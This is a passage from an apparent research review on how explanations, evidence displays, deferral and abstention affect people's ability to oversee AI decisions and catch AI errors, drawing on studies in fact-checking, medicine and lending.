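Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld take a stricter view in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant. They compare the highlighted path through the maze to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is quick to check even though finding it could take an enormous search. Checking a path takes time proportional to its length, while solving the maze may mean exploring every branch.

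A faulty step in a reasoning trace shows that the AI's reason is bad, but the answer could still be right, since people and machines can both reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Similarly, when an AI gives an illegal path through a maze, there could still be a legal path to the same exit.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published tests of explanations by whether the explanation allowed verification. All five tests with verifiable explanations achieved complementarity. Only three of the other 24 did, and those three also achieved it without an explanation, when people saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence. But Fok and Weld classified the tests after the results were public, so hindsight could have influenced which explanations they judged to allow verification.

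The two accounts agree about mazes but disagree about lending. On the cost-benefit view, a lender could improve oversight by paying officers for accuracy or making the explanation easier to read. Fok and Weld's view implies that neither would help much, because no explanation lets an officer verify today that someone will repay over the next three years. An officer can still verify some facts behind a forecast, such as whether a missed payment was a disputed phone bill. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree. The most useful part of an explanation for a predicted default is therefore likely to be whatever the officer can check in the file.

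Feature highlights can also reveal a bad reason behind a right answer. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read biographies and decided whether to override an AI's guess that the person was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words such as "research". They suspected gender bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. The gendered highlights revealed at most a flaw in the model's method and didn't show which of its guesses were wrong.

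### When the case itself is unclear

The largest mazes were hard because they took effort, but each had one exit that anyone could confirm. With medical images and loan applications, a person can often study the case for as long as they like and still not know the answer. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested highlights on decisions like these. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and chose the subject's profession from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. All participants saw an AI's guess, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced that guess.

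The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer,

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

so a biography on which everyone agrees scores 0, and one on which people guess evenly among the five professions scores 1. If half of them choose "surgeon", it scores about 0.63. The analysis used 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong and most people in a small trial run had disagreed with it.

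On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted the AI's wrong guess less often than people without them. That advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest, people with highlights accepted the wrong guess slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, which fits Fok and Weld's theory, is that someone who already thinks a biography describes a surgeon can see that the AI relied on the wrong words, while someone who is unsure has nothing to compare the highlights with.

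The catch rate followed the same pattern. Highlights raised it on easy biographies and made no difference on the hardest, but for this measure the change with difficulty was not statistically significant. Even on the easiest cases, people with highlights caught the AI's errors less often than people with no AI answered correctly, so the highlights offset only part of the harm done by the AI's guess.

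Together with the maze results, this suggests that explanations are likely to help only in a fairly narrow range of cases. The overseer must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one by checking it, and the explanation must make checking take much less effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear-cut but high-volume work, such as moderating obvious violations on an online platform, might qualify. Overseers do this work partly because there is so much of it, and a highlighted phrase saves them from reading the whole post.

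### Rationales in a real screening process

Organisations often want explanations for judgements with no agreed answer, such as which ideas deserve funding. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions on 48 health equity proposals. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

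The rationale made screeners more likely to follow the recommendation, especially when it was to reject, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the 2025 version of the study found that recommendations improved decisions compared with unaided screening, with or without rationales, but that the latest version found an improvement only without them.

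Wright reports that rationales led screeners to reject many more proposals that an independent panel of experts thought should advance. The researchers also found fewer "productive overrides", in which a screener in effect catches an AI error, and they attribute this to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The panel's opinion is only a proxy, since nobody knows which rejected projects would have succeeded.

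An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, gives a clue to why this happened. The screeners applied both factual and subjective criteria. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a factual criterion, including a rationale made no difference to how often screeners complied. On subjective criteria, it raised compliance by 12 percentage points. Screeners can check a factual claim against the proposal with or without GPT-4's reasons, but they can't check an opinion that way, so a fluent rationale may influence them more.

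Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse movements in that version. Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with a rationale. Close reading may have led them to find mistakes, but the researchers also mention that screeners who already disagreed may have clicked around looking for support.

The 72 experts responded to rationales much as the 156 other screeners did. However, "expert" here meant someone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, and a sponsor may know little about the medicine in a proposal.

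### Readers with medical training

Physicians in Xu and colleagues' second experiment resisted wrong rationales much better than the public did. The 153 primary care physicians had to identify a skin disease from a photograph, from among hundreds of possible diseases. Xu and colleagues report that the physicians benefited from the AI's help whether or not the AI was right. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, says that the influence of rationales falls sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

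However, bad advice could not lower the physicians' accuracy by much, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Laypeople, who had only two options, started at 69.7% accuracy. Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

The rationales also did not make the physicians more accurate. Accuracy rose by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% with the prediction and a rationale, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

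Digital Health Insights reports that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had read a rationale. Among laypeople, rationales for wrong diagnoses had the opposite effect. Better-matched confidence could help in a clinic where doctors ask for a second opinion on cases they are unsure about, though it doesn't correct an error by itself. Measuring only the accuracy of final diagnoses would miss this benefit.

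Specialists have gained accuracy from explanations too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher when they saw an AI's diagnosis with explanations than when they saw the diagnosis alone. Balanced accuracy gives melanomas and harmless spots equal weight, however many there are of each, so the gain may have come from fewer false alarms rather than more melanomas caught.

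The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* improved appropriate reliance, with no measurable change in how many AI errors people caught. That is a better result than Kim and colleagues' participants had, and a designer who mainly wants people to stop rejecting good advice could reasonably count it as a success.

### Reading a reasoning trace

The most encouraging result for reasoning traces also comes from medicine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had radiologists diagnose sample cases with help from a language model whose output came in different formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. The list apparently did no better than the diagnosis alone, even though it gave radiologists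 alternatives to consider.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The overall gain in accuracy doesn't establish this, since it could also come from physicians deferring more to the model, but the explanation is plausible for this group. A trace might move from a feature of the scan to what it suggests and then to a diagnosis. A radiologist can look for the feature and knows what it usually means, so they can check each step. The laypeople who read about an asymmetrical mole could see the asymmetry but couldn't judge what the model inferred from it.

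Readers can also check the steps in logic problems. That may be why, in Cohen and colleagues' small experiment with law school admission questions, people who read a language model's explanation caught more errors and followed more right answers than people who saw only the answer. If the explanations had only made people more deferential, they would not have caught more errors.

These advantages weaken as a trace gets longer. The written directions through a maze were the simplest kind of trace, with every step open to inspection, but they did not help people reject wrong exits. Readers had to keep their place in the text and on the maze at the same time. The highlighted line removed that work, and the change of colour removed nearly all the work that remained. A developer who wants overseers to use a trace can do something similar by placing each step beside the part of the scan or file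 it refers to and marking any step that conflicts with another. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, that would have meant putting the two population figures next to the claim about two-thirds, so that nobody had to notice the contradiction unaided.

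## Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI that assesses a loan or checks a fact finds relevant material and draws a conclusion. A written rationale presents both together, but a designer can choose to show the material and hide the conclusion. The loan officer would then see the applicant's missed payment, the phone company's letter dropping its claim and the outcomes of similar loans, but not the AI's recommendation to decline.

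Showing the evidence without a verdict might separate help from persuasion. Suppose the system found the letter but gave it too little weight. An officer who reads "decline" and a fluent paragraph of reasons has to spot the misjudgement and reject it, whereas one who sees only the payment and the letter may simply reach the right answer. Hiding the verdict does much less good if the system never found the letter, because the officer is working from the same incomplete material.

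### One fact-checker, ten displays

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind by showing people different parts of one AI fact-checker's output. Because every display used the same AI, differences in results between displays can't come from differences between AI systems. People judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and the judgments of specially trained raters served as the correct answers.

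The fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for material supporting or contradicting them, picked out the most relevant quotations, wrote its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict, so 31 out of 50 would mean 62%.

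The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But the AI did badly where its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

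Jain and colleagues used these 280 sentences to compare displays. They divided people into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. The table gives the accuracy of individual people in the main groups.

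| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed write-ups | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

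The column for wrong verdicts gives the catch rate, where the 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The rise in the catch rate, from 61.5% to 64.0%, could be due to chance.

Adding both the reasoning and the verdict helped people most when the AI was right, but people who saw both missed more than half of its errors. Adding a confidence figure to these didn't fix the problem. Adding a verdict and a confidence figure without the reasoning also lowered the share of errors people caught. The verdict alone and the reasoning without a verdict each helped when the AI was right. People caught fewer errors with either one, but those drops weren't statistically significant.

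In signal detection terms, the quotations helped people tell right AI verdicts from wrong ones, even though they couldn't see the verdicts, while the full write-up mostly made people readier to agree with the AI. If any answer that differs from the AI's counts as an override, the group averages give a sensitivity of about 0.85 for people without help and 1.18 for people with quotations. The criterion, which is higher when people are readier to agree, changed little (0.14 and 0.23). With the reasoning and verdict added, sensitivity fell back to 0.95 and the criterion rose to 0.60.

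The two opposed write-ups, a simple form of debate, may have failed because people ignored them. They contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

Paying people for accuracy did not remove the harm from showing them the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Without AI help, participants offered the bonus were right on 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those not offered it. Participants offered the bonus who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze task, a larger bonus did reduce over-reliance, perhaps because extra effort was almost certain to expose the AI's error.

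### What happened when people had practised

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations, to take a majority vote. The vote was right 84.5% of the time on the 280 sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, it brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. This combination achieved complementarity and judged about 38 more sentences correctly than the same division of work with unaided people.

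Some of those 38 may have come from practice. The researchers had let people from earlier rounds take part again, and the next round showed how much such people could improve. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences without AI help rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Combining the AI with a majority vote of people gave 90.3% when they had no help and 90.5% when they saw the evidence, which was no real improvement. People who saw everything, including the verdict and its confidence, were 70.0% accurate, worse than people with no help.

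People who have learned to find good sources themselves presumably gain less from the sources the AI finds. The AI's verdict could still mislead them, because it was often wrong on these sentences. So if an organisation tests a display on new staff, a feature that helped them in the test could stop helping, or start doing harm, a few months later.

The 91.3% may also be slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result. The experiment also covered only one task, and its participants were recruited online and were not professional fact-checkers. Two follow-ups on other tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tested other kinds of help, such as candidate answers, so they don't show whether evidence alone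 works on those tasks.

### Retrieved passages compared with explanations

An earlier and much smaller experiment found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group had no help, and another saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. A third read an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs, including its verdict. A fourth saw explanations for both sides, and a fifth saw the paragraphs together with the single explanation.

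| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read the paragraphs were about as accurate overall (73%) as people who read ChatGPT's explanation (74%), while people with no help were 59% accurate. But those who read the paragraphs caught 54% of ChatGPT's errors, compared with 35% for those who read its explanation.

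The last row matters to a designer who hopes to show everything. People who had both the paragraphs and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, about as long as those who had only the paragraphs, so they probably read the paragraphs. They still caught fewer errors than people who never saw the explanation. With 16 people in each group, this result is only suggestive, but it fits Jain and colleagues' finding that a verdict can undo the benefit of the evidence beside it.

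The two experiments also allow a rough estimate of when hiding the verdict costs accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' data, people shown the verdict and reasoning scored about 7 points higher than people shown only evidence when the AI was right, and about 19 points lower when it was wrong. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, the two displays come out level when

7 × p = 19 × (1 − p)

which gives a *p* of about 73%. The same sum for Si and colleagues' paragraphs and explanations gives about 70%. Above that level, showing the verdict would produce more right answers overall, assuming people responded in the same way, but they would still miss more of the AI's errors. The break-even point also helps explain why evidence alone did so well on the 280 sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time.

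### Evidence beside an AI answer

Many products can't hide the AI's answer, because the answer is what the person has to check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this situation at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They gave 162 people details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into 30% of the details. People checked the details using the whole article, three passages retrieved from it, or an explanation by a language model.

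| Material for checking | Answers accepted | Catch rate | False overrides | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 86.5% | About 41% | About 2% | 25.4 |

The catch rates and false overrides are calculated from the reported acceptance and accuracy. Since 70% of the answers were right, people with passages accepted slightly too few, and people with explanations accepted far too many. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant.

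Sensitivity was also about the same, between 1.8 and 2.0, but the criterion was about 0.1 with passages, 0.4 with the whole article and 1.2 with explanations. The passages seem to have made people readier to reject answers without making them better at recognising wrong ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when three passages didn't contain enough to confirm it. This is consistent with the gain in sensitivity from Jain and colleagues' quotations, because their unaided raters had to search the whole web, while people with the whole article already had all the evidence.

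The explanations were biased towards acceptance because the researchers instructed the language model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. A model asked for a neutral assessment might have done less damage. The effect was also concentrated in answers that people had to piece together, such as a study's main finding. For simple facts such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of material.

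### Evidence for and against every option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), computer scientist Tim Miller proposes an approach he calls evaluative AI. The person decides which possible answers to consider, and the system supplies evidence for and against each without necessarily recommending one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask for the evidence for and against it, then do the same for influenza.

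Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version for judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. They measured how strongly each fact about the house supported each price:

weight of evidence = log (chance of this fact if the price is high ÷ chance of this fact if it is not)

The formula is the same for low and medium prices. A positive weight supports the price category in question, and a negative weight counts against it. If good construction is three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, then good construction has a weight of log 3 in favor of a high price.

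Each of 302 people judged 12 houses, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Over-reliance here means choosing the same wrong price as the AI, even when the display did not show the AI's choice.

| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI's price and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence about the AI's price, with the price hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all three prices, with the AI's choice hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% |

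Hiding the verdict reduced over-reliance by about 20 points, whether people saw evidence about one unnamed price or about every price. But people who saw evidence about one unnamed price couldn't easily tell what it was for, and often ignored it. People who saw evidence about every price used it more, and their probability estimates were the most accurate of the three groups. People who avoided the AI's wrong price weren't always right, though, because they could have picked the other wrong one.

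*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the study, 375 people estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Some had no help, some saw the AI's estimate, and others saw evidence for and against, with or without the estimate. A final group could open the evidence by clicking a button. The groups' estimates didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but people with evidence took 52 to 57 seconds per case, compared with about 41 for those without it. Only 63% of the people who had to click for the evidence opened all of it.

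People may also have relied on the evidence instead of examining the case themselves. When describing how they decided, 92% of people without AI mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, such as a degree or part-time work, compared with 59% of those who saw only the evidence. So hiding the verdict doesn't guarantee that people will think through the case themselves.

The two studies may disagree partly because of how often the AI was wrong. When an AI is wrong half the time, any display that makes people agree with it less has an advantage, but Kornowicz's model was right on 15 of the 20 individuals in his sample. In both studies, "evidence" meant the model's view of facts already on the screen. Jain and colleagues' quotations gave people facts they might not have found, which seems more likely to help them catch an error.

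### When evidence alone is impractical

The most obvious drawback is time. Si and colleagues' participants needed about 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and one minute with the explanation. They can't have read everything closely, because ten paragraphs averaging 188 words would take nearly eight minutes at an ordinary reading pace. A platform that reviews thousands of posts an hour can't have reviewers read the paragraphs for every post, but it could for the few hundred that its system classifies with the least confidence.

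Evidence also has to mean something to the person who sees it. In a study by Tschandl and colleagues, for example, seeing similar skin images with known diagnoses did not make clinicians more accurate. Some verdicts also don't rest on a short list of evidence. A system might predict a loan default from dozens of facts that each have a small effect and wouldn't persuade anyone alone. Showing a loan officer the three facts with the largest effects would leave out most of the basis for the prediction.

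A designer who has to show a verdict can still make the evidence easy to reach. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictitious model Theta, adding links to sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. But *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked on links only 22% to 28% of the time. Its experiment instead put the documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed. Among people who saw no written explanation, 83% did this, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. An explanation may therefore discourage people from checking the sources it describes. Everyone in this experiment could open the documents, so it doesn't show how much the documents helped people catch errors.

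### How selected evidence can mislead

Hiding a verdict doesn't remove the AI's influence if the same AI chooses the evidence. A system that wrongly predicts an applicant will default might display her missed payment and her high rent but leave out the phone company's letter. The officer would see only genuine documents and would probably refuse the loan.

Le and colleagues found a case like this with a house that belonged in the high price range. The model's evidence was entirely in favour of a medium price and strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence about all three price ranges and explained their choice in writing chose medium. Although they saw no verdict, the evidence led them to the model's mistake.

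Evidence can be incomplete without being slanted in this way. Si and colleagues' ten paragraphs contained everything needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases, and people were much less accurate in the rest. Readers of the paragraphs were also more confident than readers of the explanations, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

The way a system searches can also slant the evidence. Irons and colleagues retrieved passages by matching words in the AI's answer, which favours the parts of the article that resemble it. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, especially in documents too long for people to check. Warren's team removed the names of sources from the documents in their study, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

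Jain and colleagues' display partly protected against these problems. Software checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. People could see the AI's search queries and the results it had not selected, and they could search the web themselves. A lender could similarly let officers open the whole file and give them a list of the documents the system left out. Without that list, an officer shown three genuine documents would not know that the system had left out a fourth.

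## Abstaining and handing the case to a person

A system can also give verdicts on most cases and withhold them on the rest, which researchers call selective prediction. A lender might let an AI judge 900 of its 1,000 weekly loan applications and send the other 100 to loan officers, with a notice that the AI gave no verdict. Jain and colleagues divided the work this way, leaving people the sentences on which their fact-checker had the lowest confidence.

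In plain selective prediction, whether the AI abstains depends only on how uncertain it is. In a related method, learning to defer, the choice also depends on how likely the person is to be right. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right about an applicant, it should keep the case when the officer's chance is 50% and hand it over when the officer's chance is 80%. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues proposed deferral in 2018 as a way to make joint decisions fairer and more accurate, and Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 how to train a model and its deferral rule together.

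In some workplaces the AI alone decides every case it doesn't hand over, which saves labour but leaves those verdicts unchecked. In others a person still decides every case, and when the AI abstains, that person just doesn't see its verdict.

### Choosing which cases to hand over

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple rule for an AI that sorts photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contain an animal. About seven in ten contain none, because wind or heat set off the camera.

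1. The AI gives each image a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that an animal is more likely.
2. The designer picks a lower and an upper threshold. The system defers on scores between them and decides the other images itself.
3. Using past images with known answers, the designer tries many pairs of thresholds and calculates the joint accuracy of each pair.
4. The designer keeps the most accurate pair that defers on no more than a chosen share of images.

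The joint accuracy is:

share kept × AI's accuracy on kept cases + share deferred × people's accuracy on deferred cases

Suppose a lender has these records for 1,000 past applications, each judged once by the AI and once by an unaided officer.

| AI's probability of repayment | Applications | AI right | Officers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 20–40% | 100 | 70 | 72 |
| 40–60% | 100 | 55 | 70 |
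| 60–80% | 250 | 175 | 180 |
| 80–100% | 400 | 360 | 320 |

The AI alone gets 795 right and the officers alone get 762. If the system defers when its estimate is between 40% and 60%, the total rises to 810, and officers have 100 files to read. Widening the range to between 20% and 80% raises the total to 817, but officers then have 450 files to read. At ten minutes a file, reading the extra 350 takes about 58 hours and adds only seven right decisions, so a lender might well cap deferral at 10% and accept 810.

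Bondi and colleagues chose to defer 1% of images to people. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. They estimate that people would spend about three hours a month on the deferred images, compared with 302 hours on all of them. The larger figure assumes ten seconds for every image. If the easy ones took one second, as they also suggest, checking everything would take about 33 hours, and deferring would save about 30 hours a month rather than 299.

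When a person makes every decision, the AI's uncertainty is a poor guide to when its output will help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, propose estimating the benefit directly:

value of showing the output = person's chance of error without it − person's chance of error with it

One study used records of people sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent to test when to show them the AI's label. People were correct on about 79% of emails with no help and about 76% when they always saw the label. Showing the label only on the emails where it was estimated to help most, at most 30% of them, gave an accuracy of about 81%. Showing it on the most uncertain emails never beat showing nothing, because the AI can also be wrong on emails that people find hard.

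Giacchetta and colleagues then ran live studies with 545 people, comparing their rule with letting people request help themselves. People were more accurate on noisy photographs under the rule (80% against 77%), but there was no significant difference on emails. People followed the AI's label on 85% of emails when the system showed it unprompted and on 96% when they had asked for it. Some of that gap may arise because people ask for advice when they are already willing to take it.

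### The assumption behind the simulations

Most estimates of joint accuracy, including the lender's 810, use decisions that people made without any AI. These estimates are reliable only if an officer who reads "the model defers" decides just as they would have without AI. If the notice lowered the officers' accuracy on the deferred applications from 70% to 55%, deferring would have no benefit.

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption with 198 people, who each judged 80 images on which the system had deferred. With each image, the screen showed a notice of the deferral, the AI's prediction, both, or neither. The two approximate figures in the table are inferred from the published averages.

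| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral announced | 61.9% right | About 58.9% right |
| Deferral not announced | 58.4% right | About 56.4% right |

The assumption failed here, because people did best when they learned that the AI had deferred but not what it would have predicted. The researchers suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder, although they did not measure time or effort.

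Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions affected people's accuracy more than correct ones did. Without the deferral notice, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the AI got wrong. People and the AI tended to struggle with the same images, so people were often unsure about the images the AI got wrong.

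The researchers chose the 80 images so that the AI was right on half of them. Across all the images it deferred, the AI was right on 57.7%, and at that rate the same two effects would nearly cancel out, leaving a loss of less than one point. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other tasks. Two experts on the Serengeti images also did better with the notice, but two people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

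People's accuracy can also depend on which cases the system sends them. Deferral rules tend to pick out whatever was rare in the AI's training data. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), three common rules each deferred on 10% of a set of chest X-rays. Collapsed lungs made up only 3% of the training images, but the X-rays each rule deferred included 38% to 48% of all the collapsed lungs in the set. A radiologist who received them would see far more collapsed lungs than usual.

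Pesenti and colleagues tested whether such a mix affects judgment by asking 226 people to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. Recognition of the galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they were the majority. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have felt that a different one was due, and their switches were more often wrong. A designer who measured these people on a balanced set would have overestimated their performance on the deferred one.

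### When the screen is blank for one diagnosis

A deferral is harder to interpret when the AI assesses the same patient for several conditions and withholds only some of its verdicts. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each has its own standard treatment.

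Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each of the three causes from 0 to 100. One group saw all the scores, and the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the system withheld a score, or would have withheld it from the group that saw them all.

| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
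|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Misleading scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to their level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the misleading scores. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unneeded one.

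Perhaps clinicians took the blank to mean that the AI had found no sign of the disease. They had each ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but people can accept a statement in the instructions and forget it when they are diagnosing a patient. The scores on screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure already has an explanation for the breathlessness and may not consider pneumonia.

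The figures fit the crowding-out account slightly better. If clinicians had read the blank as "no disease", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments, and they did not. But the estimates are imprecise, and the no-AI cases always came first, so fatigue may explain part of the rise in missed treatments.

A system's silence can mean that a patient's risk is higher than usual, so a clinician may be wrong to find it reassuring. Suppose 20% of these patients have pneumonia, and a calibrated system defers whenever it puts the chance between 40% and 60%. A deferred patient then has about a 50% chance of pneumonia, more than double the usual rate, and the clinician should look harder for it.

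Jabbour and colleagues decided which of their system's predictions to withhold by using the patients' true diagnoses, which no hospital could give a real system. They withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would still show some of the wrong ones. The experiment therefore isolates how clinicians respond to a deferral, but it probably overstates how well selective prediction would work on a ward.

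The rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher than without AI for the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, and 13 points higher for the other 181. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare such groups reliably.

### What abstention does to later advice

An abstention can also affect how people treat the advice that follows it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing a pension. They answered each question alone, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. The AI gave one group advice every time, but responded "No advice available" to the other group on two of the middle questions. The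 researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's choice on the last two questions, when the AI advised both groups.

| | AI always advised | AI had abstained twice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves expert | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The difference between the two rows is statistically significant, though the small fall among non-experts could by itself be chance. How expert people believed they were predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy before seeing advice did not.

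Better advice can't explain the result. The software picked the two abstentions at random, regardless of the AI's uncertainty, and each question had two good answers so that the AI could always recommend one. People were responding to the experience of using an AI that sometimes gave no advice. They had also read that it would advise only when its input was highly valuable, but self-rated experts in the two groups accepted advice about equally often until the first abstention, which suggests that the description alone was not enough.

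Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in the experts' willingness to accept advice more than it increased that willingness. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, those who always received advice switched answers 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. For those who experienced abstentions, the figures were 60.6% and 67.2%. Experts in the abstention group also reported that dealing with the AI took less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that this explains the increase in acceptance, but in their own analysis it accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase.

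Experts who had seen the AI abstain got 87% of the last two answers right, compared with 78% for experts who had not. This is encouraging for a lender whose senior officers ignore good advice, but the benefit for catching errors is less clear. Since the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment can't show whether these experts had become better at recognising good advice or just more willing to accept any advice. If they were just more willing, they would be less watchful when an AI that abstained on its doubtful cases was confidently wrong on others.

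### Errors that nobody receives

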